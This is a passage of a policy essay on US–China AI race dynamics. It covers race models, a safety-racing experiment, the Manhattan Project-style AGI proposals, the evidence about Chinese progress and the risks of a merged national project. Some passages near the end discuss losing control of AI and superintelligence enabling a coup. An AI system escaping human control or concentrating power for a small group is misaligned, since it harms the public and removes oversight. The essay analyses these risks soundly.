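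Their use of the missile gap is less convincing. In their account, Khrushchev boasted so that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete, but the Americans hurried instead. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had. Doing so might have reduced the number of Atlas squadrons, but the Atlas deadline was set before the highest forecasts, and the plan for 1,000 Minutemen came after those forecasts were corrected. The model also assumes that a state knows how likely each rival capability is, whereas the Air Force believed figures that were false.

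Two further results complicate the idea that a larger lead makes a race safer. In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a losing project may run dangerous tests too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides then cut safety further, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in related work by Stafford and others, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A leader who correctly sees a large lead may feel able to slow down while its rival becomes more reckless.

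### When a disaster costs more than defeat

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster, and a team loses no more from a disaster than it gains from success. A race for superintelligence might not fit that assumption, because the disaster could be human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, allows the harm from losing control, *C*, to exceed the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1. In its model, each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, a kind of study the preprint describes as very uncertain.

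For a race in which the winner gains everything and success depends closely on capability, the preprint's formulas show how high *C* must be before the leading state prefers to pause.

| Leader's perceived lead | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Pauses whatever *C* is | *C* of at least 1.4 |

Suppose the leader is really 0.2 ahead (on a different scale from the earlier examples) and thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival races, the leader pauses when it knows its lead but races when it believes the two are level. If that ratio is ten instead of three, it pauses either way. Mistakes about the rival's progress can thus stop affecting the choice once leaders fear the technology enough. Compton reasoned in a similar way in 1942, when he judged the risk of igniting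 the atmosphere to be worse than the danger of a German victory.

This result depends on *C* being able to exceed 1 and on states having only two choices. With a range of safety levels, a frightened leader could cut some precautions and keep others. The preprint does not model uncertainty about who is ahead, but it conjectures that such uncertainty would make a mutual pause more stable. That is plausible for governments that admit they do not know, but less so for a government that assumes the worst, because falsely believing that the rival is equally advanced makes pausing less attractive.

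The preprint also identifies conditions in which both states prefer a mutual pause but each would race if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence. A state in a trust dilemma races only because it believes its rival will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it gains by racing whatever the rival does. Knowing the true lead may not be enough to prevent haste in a trust dilemma, since leaders also need to know what the rival intends. Katzke and Futerman therefore propose ways for each state to verify that the other is not building superintelligence. Their argument assumes that governments put survival first and understand what is at stake.

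### An experiment with two players

The models assume that states calculate well, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them to run imaginary companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

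Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who was unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent cap, for example, had a 30 per cent risk.

The payoffs rewarded small cuts in safety and severely punished large ones under the highest cap. In a nine-round race, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. If one was unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and earn about 99 units on average. If both were always unsafe, each would average about 7 units.

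Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that players would be safer under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap and that a player's general taste for risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time under each cap in the sample used for the main regressions, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

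The researchers added the 10 per cent cap later, after seeing that players did not behave as their first model had predicted. Players under this cap acted unsafely 64 per cent of the time, which was significantly more than under the other caps in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. The groups also differed in more than their caps. About 69 per cent of players under the 10 per cent cap were South African, compared with 23 per cent under the 60 per cent cap, and those under the 10 per cent cap played in a later wave.

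The other findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The clearest is that players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player would switch from safe to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. In a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the association may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. The researchers warn against concluding that one choice caused the next.

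The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest regression that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. In more detailed versions, being ahead was associated with safer choices when both players had just chosen safely, but the result was statistically significant in only one of them. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely than those behind to make another.

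Each player in the experiment could see the opponent's position, last choice, earnings and accumulated risk, so the perceived lead was the true lead and the experiment did not test mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress. To test them, researchers would have to show some players a false or incomplete report of their opponent's position, then correct it and see whether those players became safer. They would also need a disaster that harmed both players, because unsafe play in this experiment could ruin only the player who chose it.

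## The AI Manhattan Project proposals and the evidence about China

Players in that experiment could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, but American officials have to infer China's progress in AI from released models, chip supplies and policy documents. In 2024, people in and around Washington made three proposals based on this kind of evidence and modeled on the Manhattan Project. They differed in what was to be built and in their assumptions about China.

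### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. In one of the essays, *The Project*, he predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by some time between late 2026 and 2028. The leading AI companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time. The researchers might still work for companies, but the government would be in command, an arrangement he compared to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presented this as a forecast,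 but he also called the project the only sane option.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models at best equal to those of second-tier American companies, and often copies of American ones. He worried that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, China could steal the algorithms and build larger computing clusters, since in ten years it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists among his main claims that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to the Party within 12 to 24 months.

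In 1942 Compton wanted to hurry because he thought Germany was a year ahead. Aschenbrenner thought the United States was comfortably ahead but had to hurry because it was about to lose its lead. He argued that Americans should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort, which is a worst-case estimate of China's intentions. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, asked what basis there was for this assumption.

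Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for safety. A project with a two-year lead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, but a two-month lead would be too short to stop at all. The race models mostly support this argument. However, he also makes the worst-case assumption that China has already stolen the latest algorithms. Leaders who assume this will estimate their own lead at close to zero, whatever it really is, and will never believe they have time for a six-month pause.

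### The draft order

In July 2024, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described an executive order that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, were drafting. The order would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. Industry-led agencies would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The article mentions neither AGI nor any estimate of Chinese progress.

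Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, but the institute said it was not an official position. The Trump campaign would not confirm it. The Post named Anduril, Palantir and Scale, which already had Pentagon contracts, as companies likely to gain from more military spending on AI.

Of the three proposals, this one would have cut safety checks most directly. It called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and it was meant to replace an order by President Biden that required safety testing for the next generation of AI systems. But the investors and start-ups who wanted Biden's order repealed complained that it burdened them and stifled innovation, an objection that did not depend on competition from China.

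### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations in the Commission's report that year, with the AGI programme at the top. The Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) opens with a letter to Congress dated 19 November. Congress created the Commission to report on how trade with China affects national security, and it can only advise.

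The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, is for programmes of the highest national priority. Suppliers have to fill orders with this rating before any others.

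The Commission proposed that existing companies do the work, a looser arrangement than Groves's secret army project, which had its own factories and towns. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The government could tighten its control later. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act also lets the president direct the supply of scarce goods. If a government project took all the advanced chips, companies could no longer train frontier models on their own. She adds that it is unclear how far a president could go without Congress or the courts.

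The Commission set two different standards for AGI, the goal of the race. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. This ambiguity would leave contractors unsure when their work was finished and intelligence analysts unsure which Chinese achievement to watch for.

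At a hearing that The Washington Times (2024) reported, Kuiken argued for hurrying because the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first. This claim is about *D*, the loss if the rival wins, not *p*, the probability that China was close enough to win.

Some critics accepted the race and objected only to using the Manhattan Project as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) thought American leadership in AGI was vital. But they preferred the model of the Apollo programme, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society, to that of a narrowly focused weapons project.

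### What the Commission knew about China

The Commission itself reported that the United States led in most of what AI needs. It cited an American think tank's estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. In February 2024, more than a dozen engineers and industry insiders had told The New York Times that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in April that the gap was at least two years. By June, some analysts thought the best models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu AI matched GPT-4 by some measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 fifteen months earlier.

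The Commission treated Chinese boasts more carefully than the CIA had treated Khrushchev's in 1959. A Huawei executive claimed that the company's 910B chip reached up to 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models, and beat it in some other tests. The Commission also cited an American study that found the chip had improved less than advertised, and that Huawei was using fewer of its cores than in the previous version, probably because of manufacturing trouble. The Commission doubted that China could catch up in high-end AI chips on its own with current technology.

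So the Commission, like Aschenbrenner, wanted to hurry to protect a lead it thought China might close. It did not claim that the United States was behind in AI. It called the two countries "neck-and-neck" in a group of technologies that included batteries and quantum computing. Readers could easily miss that the phrase described the whole group, and news reports about the AGI recommendation repeated it.

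### Lovely's objection and the reply to it

On the day the report came out, Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission who also advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report for evidence of this and found none. AGI appeared only a handful of times in its nearly 800 pages, always in recommendations that the United States race to build it. Lovely compared the claim to the missile gap and asked why the Commission would have left out solid evidence if it had any, though he did not deny that China was racing.

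Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the text, but they are not evidence of what the Chinese government was doing. His main and stronger objection is that the Commission had documented China's wish to lead the world in AI, and Helberg turned this into a race for a specific, much more ambitious goal.

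The comparison with the missile gap is only partly apt. In 1957 the intelligence agencies forecast missile numbers and dates, which satellite photographs later proved wrong. Helberg's claim gave neither, so it is harder to disprove. A photograph of a data centre could not show whether its owners were trying to build AGI or a commercial product such as a shopping assistant.

The best reply to Lovely is that a state can redirect its efforts quickly and keep its intentions secret. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares China with Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously within a year and a half, once it had decided to concentrate on the problem. The Chinese state has concentrated its resources in this way before. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 after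 a national programme called Project 596. If the Chinese government decided on an AGI programme today, it would have no reason to announce it, so official plans from 2017 are weak evidence about its present policy.

Google's example also shows where this reply is weak. Google already had researchers, data centres and chips of its own design. China had researchers and electricity but was short of advanced chips, and an order from Beijing could not produce them in a few months. Aschenbrenner answered that China could make do with older manufacturing methods. He estimated that Huawei's chips gave a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money, an extra expense that a determined state could afford. But he admitted that it was uncertain how many China could make, and the Commission thought China unlikely to make enough to meet expected growth in demand.

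Secrecy can explain why there is no evidence of a Chinese programme, as Groves reasoned about Germany in 1944, but it is not evidence that one exists. Even a secret programme can leave visible signs. Flyorov guessed that an American bomb project existed because American physicists had stopped publishing. In 2024, by contrast, Chinese AI companies were still publishing papers and giving away models. About 50 of them were developing models, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained that there were too many and that they were wasting computing power. At least 16 local governments were pooling scarce chips in state data centres and handing out coupons so that companies could use them cheaply.

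A country concentrating everything on one goal would probably not have spread its scarcest resource so widely. These signs are good evidence against an all-out Chinese AGI programme in 2024. They are much weaker evidence against a small secret one, and they cannot show what Beijing would decide later. It therefore matters how quickly China could change course and how soon the United States would notice. McNamara faced a similar choice over missile silos and thought he would see a Soviet build-up in time to match it. A large AI programme would also be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much power, but the United States might have much less warning if Chinese spies could steal a finished model.

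### What Chinese policy documents say

The Chinese government has published a good deal about AI, most of it about industry. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google, beat China's best player at the board game Go, and Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goals of leading the world in AI by 2030 and having a core AI industry worth one trillion yuan by then, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the Commission uses. To Lovely, this target looked like ordinary industrial growth, since a country that expected machines to outdo people at nearly all work would presumably expect far more money from them.

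Later documents are similar. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread digital technology through the rest of the economy. The State Council expanded it in August 2025 with targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. China could meet these targets without training the world's most capable model.

In April 2023, however, the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which already describes a chatbot that can do many different tasks. In the same sentence, it called for attention to preventing risks. The statement shows that Chinese leaders were interested in more general AI systems, but not that they had ordered anyone to build one that could match people at everything.

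The government has also made work harder for its own companies. According to the Commission, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service must prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to show that its model gives "safe" answers. It must submit another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Party. A government that put speed above everything else would not impose these requirements. But the rules cover services offered to the public, and a secret state laboratory would not need to follow them.

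The Chinese state has also spent heavily on semiconductors. The Commission cites an estimate that state-led investment since 2014 had passed $150 billion by March 2024, and that a government-backed fund then raised another $47.5 billion. An AGI programme would need a domestic chip industry, but so would the makers of cars, telephones and weapons. The spending is therefore ambiguous evidence of an AGI programme, as Germany's heavy water was of a bomb programme.

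Governments' choices can reveal more than their plans. A commenter on *How did Leo do*, an online review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, argued that Beijing was holding up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips because it cared more about helping Huawei than about reaching AGI soon. If that is right, China was turning away what its AI companies most lacked. A government preparing for a long contest might do this to avoid depending on an enemy's chips, but it makes little sense for one that expects AGI within two or three years. The United States was not acting as if it were in a desperate race either, since Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that it had loosened its export controls by May 2026.

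### The reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step. On tests of mathematics and programming it scored close to o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. Anyone could download R1's weights. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and Trump, who had just returned to the presidency, called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

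Investors were alarmed mainly by DeepSeek's report that it had cost about $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The figure was an estimate of the cost of renting computing time for the final training run. As DeepSeek explained, it left out earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget was a mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that V3 performed nearly as well as American models 7 to 10 months older and had been cheaper to train, though by much less than people were saying. He was not a neutral judge, because his company competed with DeepSeek and he was arguing for strict export controls.

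Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik was apt in a way he may not have intended. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many missiles it was building. Similarly, R1 proved that a Chinese company could train a model close to the best in the world, but not how many chips China could obtain or what the Chinese government wanted to do with them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said openly that his company was aiming for AGI. That did not show that the Chinese government had a programme to build it, since the founders of several American companies had stated the same aim and the US government had no such programme.

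Americans who had put China two years behind had to revise their estimates. Some who had expected export controls to keep China out of the race now saw them as a failure. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls and that the United States had since banned. In their view, the effect of the tighter rules had yet to appear.

### Measuring the gap in months

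Analysts usually measure how many months China is behind. They count the time between a leading model first reaching a certain score on a set of tests and a follower reaching the same score. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 months behind the best models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks such as breaking into computer systems.

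| Date | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Chinese and American generative AI, according to industry insiders | at least 1 year |
| April 2024 | Chinese and American AI companies, according to Joe Tsai | at least 2 years |
| August 2024 | Volume production of the most advanced processors | about 5 years |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's V3 and American models, according to Amodei | 7 to 10 months |
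| May 2026 | Open models and the best models, according to Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |

The estimates measure different things, so subtracting one from another would not show how fast China has been catching up. The insiders and Tsai gave opinions, while the two figures from 2026 came from testing. Epoch AI's figure also covers open models in general. Many of the strongest are Chinese, but some American companies publish weights too, and some Chinese companies keep theirs private. Even so, the gap between released models has probably narrowed since early 2024.

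When progress speeds up, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in what models can do. If models start improving twice as fast, a follower that stays four months behind will be behind by as much progress as used to take eight months.

Cruder measures have misled people before. According to The Decoder, the Commission counted 575,258 Chinese research articles on AI and 359,415 American ones, but Aschenbrenner could find no recent breakthrough from China. In 2021 a Chinese institute announced WuDao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3. Three Western specialists replied that size alone did not make it better. In 2023 Baidu claimed that its Ernie 3.5 had beaten GPT-4 on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, but it did worse on a separate test from a group of American universities. Developers can prepare a model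 for well-known tests, so comparisons that outsiders run with unpublished tasks are more trustworthy.

### What the figures leave out

Outsiders can test only the models they can reach. Companies may finish a model months before they release it, and use it themselves in the meantime. Let *m* be the measured lag, *a* the time an American company holds back its model, and *c* the time a Chinese company holds back a comparable one. The lag between the dates on which they finished is

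*m* + *a* − *c*.

Suppose the measured lag is 4 months and the American company tests its model for 3 months before release. The true lag is 6 months if the Chinese company releases its model after 1 month, but only 1 month if it waits 6 months. An official who knows the American delay but not the Chinese one can choose a reassuring figure or an alarming one, and the published tests would not disprove either.

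Computing power also matters, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model. In Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence, huge numbers of AI systems work day and night on research to improve AI itself. A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of that workforce, so measured lags probably understate the American lead in this respect. But China's total computing power is uncertain. In 2023 its ministries planned to raise the total by about half in two years, and claimed second place behind the United States without giving a figure for the American total. Chinese companies also rent advanced chips in other countries, so a count of the chips in China would miss some of what Chinese developers use. For example, one company in Australia set up a cloud service with Nvidia's H100 chips partly to serve Chinese customers.

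Another complication is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of a better one. After R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but someone else has to build the better model first. One country could therefore be four months behind another even if it would make slow progress alone.

Whether China's progress depends on American models affects whether the United States could pause for safety work and keep its lead. If China is four months behind and progressing independently, a six-month American pause would leave the United States two months behind. If Chinese progress depends mostly on copying American models, a pause would slow China too, and the United States might stay ahead. The measured lag is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, analysts would have to see whether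 Chinese models keep improving when no new American ones are available. Nobody has been able to test this because American companies have released new models so often.

Openly published models also help followers. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade as the leading companies kept their advances secret, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* counts this as the clearest miss among his forecasts. His main remedy was to protect the American laboratories from spies, but that would do less to preserve a lead when rivals can download so much of what they need for free.

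The evidence about theft is the hardest to judge. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure a national programme, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without the government's help. Both concern what China could take, because a spy inside a laboratory might have copied the weights or learned little of value. Aschenbrenner's deadline for major leaks passed in June 2026, and a reply on *How did Leo do* suggests that it may still be too early to know whether he was right. A successful theft leaves little evidence, so officials who fear one can keep assuming it has happened.

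None of these measurements shows what the Chinese government intends. A four-month lag could occur whether Beijing had ordered a race to AGI or left dozens of companies to compete for customers.

### American policy up to October 2026

By May 2026, none of the main political steps that Aschenbrenner predicted had happened. Dubach found that the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for an AI Manhattan Project. He called this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines extend to 2028 or later.

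Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, to connect their supercomputers and scientific data and use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The mission is a state project with a director and deadlines, but it aims to use AI for scientific discovery and leaves the race to build AGI to private companies.

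In September 2026 Trump refused to slow those companies down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). A few days later, on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It adds checks rather than the speed the Commission had asked for, and the companies still compete with one another.

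On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). Clayton already oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress. If the Force comes to direct AI development, he would be responsible both for judging that progress and for keeping the United States ahead of it. The Air Force had a similar conflict of interest in the 1950s, when it estimated the Soviet missiles that its own missiles were meant to match. The conflict would be smaller if the Force only supervises the companies.

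The two governments have also begun to talk. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Reuters, 2026). Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the term "Super Intelligence", so its choice of a plainer name does not show that it is not thinking about superintelligence.

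A channel of this kind could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either side check what the other was building. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are necessary if each country races only because it expects the other to. The Soviet Union and the United States could count each other's launchers from space by the time they negotiated limits on them. Chinese and American officials have no agreed way to measure progress in AI, and so far they have announced only that they will keep talking.

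None of these measures amounts to the programme the Commission proposed in 2024, in which Congress would pay companies to reach AGI before China and put their orders for chips and equipment ahead of everyone else's. The Genesis Mission has a different goal, the accord creates no project, and the dialogue is meant to manage the rivalry. The Super Intelligence Force could most easily grow into such a programme, but a few days after its creation there was little to judge it by except its name and director. American companies were meanwhile racing one another with private money, so the government could press for speed without building anything of its own.

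## Whether a single national AI project would still race

A single national AI project would probably still race. Merging the leading American companies would end the competition between them, but it would also put the government in charge, and the government's main rival is China. The project's pace would depend on how far ahead its leaders believed they were. The Manhattan Project had no competitor at home and hurried anyway, at first because of Germany and later because of the war with Japan.

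A merger into a single national project might still make the race with China less intense. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who studied the question for Forethought, could not tell whether it would intensify the race or ease it. They add that no one should be very confident that a merger would be good.

### What a merger would change

Ending competition at home may increase caution less than expected. The government could slow competing companies by regulating them, without merging them. Teams inside a single project can also compete with each other. Yangel and Korolev both designed missiles for the Soviet state, and their rivalry added to the pressure before the R-16 explosion. Teams in an AI project might compete for chips or to have their model chosen for the next round of training, and they could cut tests to win even if they weren't thinking about China.

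A merger would also end the kinds of competition that help safety. A single project would have no skilled competitor at home to expose its mistakes, and if it worked in secret, few outsiders could expose them.

A merger would pool the country's chips, which is its main attraction in competing with China. The project could then train larger models sooner and lengthen its lead. Forethought points out that hurrying early could therefore let the project slow down later. In its view, safety work is most valuable between the first AI that matches people and the first superintelligence. A project that reached this stage further ahead could stop for longer without losing its lead.

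Other effects could shorten the lead again. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. China might merge its own companies in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States had. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and pooling its chips would save it five months. If bureaucracy delays it by two months and China saves three through a merger of its own, the American lead is still six months. But American leaders may now be less willing to use that lead for a pause. Before the merger, they might have paused for three months, half the lead. If they had won funding for the merger from Congress by promising to beat China, they might risk a pause of only six weeks. These invented numbers illustrate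 Forethought's warning that a merger could make a pause politically harder even if it lengthened the lead.

A merger might also make each country more hostile to the other. In the simplest race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a merger that raised both the lead and the enmity by half would not make the leader more cautious.

Whether a single project would reduce theft is just as uncertain. It would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Chinese spies might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. A large enough project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

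Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China and be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. China might lack the chips to speed up, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead. Regulation might also fail to restrain competing companies. This looked more likely in October 2026 than when they wrote, since the main new agreement between Washington and the companies was voluntary.

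### The case for a single project

The best argument for merging American AI companies into one national project is that it changes who the nearest rival is. An American company might be one month ahead of the next American company and four months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it stopped for two months to test a model, it would lose first place. After a merger, the nearest rival would be four months behind, so the project could run the same test and stay ahead.

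A single authority could also order a stop that covered all of the country's frontier work. When one of several companies stops, the others can carry on, and the least careful may take the lead. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this power as a key advantage of a government project, because the government could set one list of conditions for pausing without fearing that a competitor would ignore them. But the same authority could order everyone to hurry, as Groves did, whereas a reckless decision by one of several companies leaves the others free to be careful.

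Fewer projects may also mean fewer separate chances of a disaster. If five companies each ran an independent 5 per cent risk of building a system they could not control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent. A single, equally careful project would run a 5 per cent risk. This comparison overstates the benefit of merging, because the companies use similar methods and so their failures would not be independent. The merged project might also build more powerful models sooner, and it would have fewer chances than five companies to find and share a way to control such systems.

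Finally, two governments may find it easier to bargain than many firms would. Five American companies and five Chinese ones make 25 pairs of rivals across the Pacific, compared with one pair if each country has a single national project. The governments could negotiate for their companies without merging them, but each would then have to make its own companies comply with any deal. Two national projects would still leave out programmes in other countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though most were probably far too small to compete with the leaders.

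*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with lightly regulated private development and rates the dangers of each.

| Danger | US national project | Private companies, light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting harmful rule, such as a global dictatorship | High | Medium |

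Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI, judge that a single national project would still carry a high risk of losing control of AI, even though it could impose safeguards centrally. They think a merger would mainly reduce the danger from terrorists while increasing the danger of war. However, the project they rated would also try to take control of AI development everywhere, which would alarm China more than a merger alone.

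### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have good reason to steal the project's work, or to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal enough to keep up.

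They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realise how much superintelligence mattered, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, power use and recruitment would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race. That would require a very close race, in which the United States had no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

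This last point is a serious objection to merging. A long lead gives a project time for tests, but it also gives the rival the strongest reason to attack, so the project's leaders could not gain that time without some danger.

It is unclear how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined project. The political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. China's leaders would also be acting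 on a perceived lead, and they could attack because they wrongly believed an American project was almost finished.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that if the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, as the race assumes, losing control of AI is more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain such an advantage. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, which leaves the least time to find out whether methods of control still work. A government that believes the winner will take everything therefore has more reason to doubt that it can control the AI it builds.

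Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators would give a small group enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman fear a coup and point out that a hurried, secret project would escape public scrutiny. Secrecy would also make a dangerous schedule harder to challenge, since the people most likely to object would not know about it.

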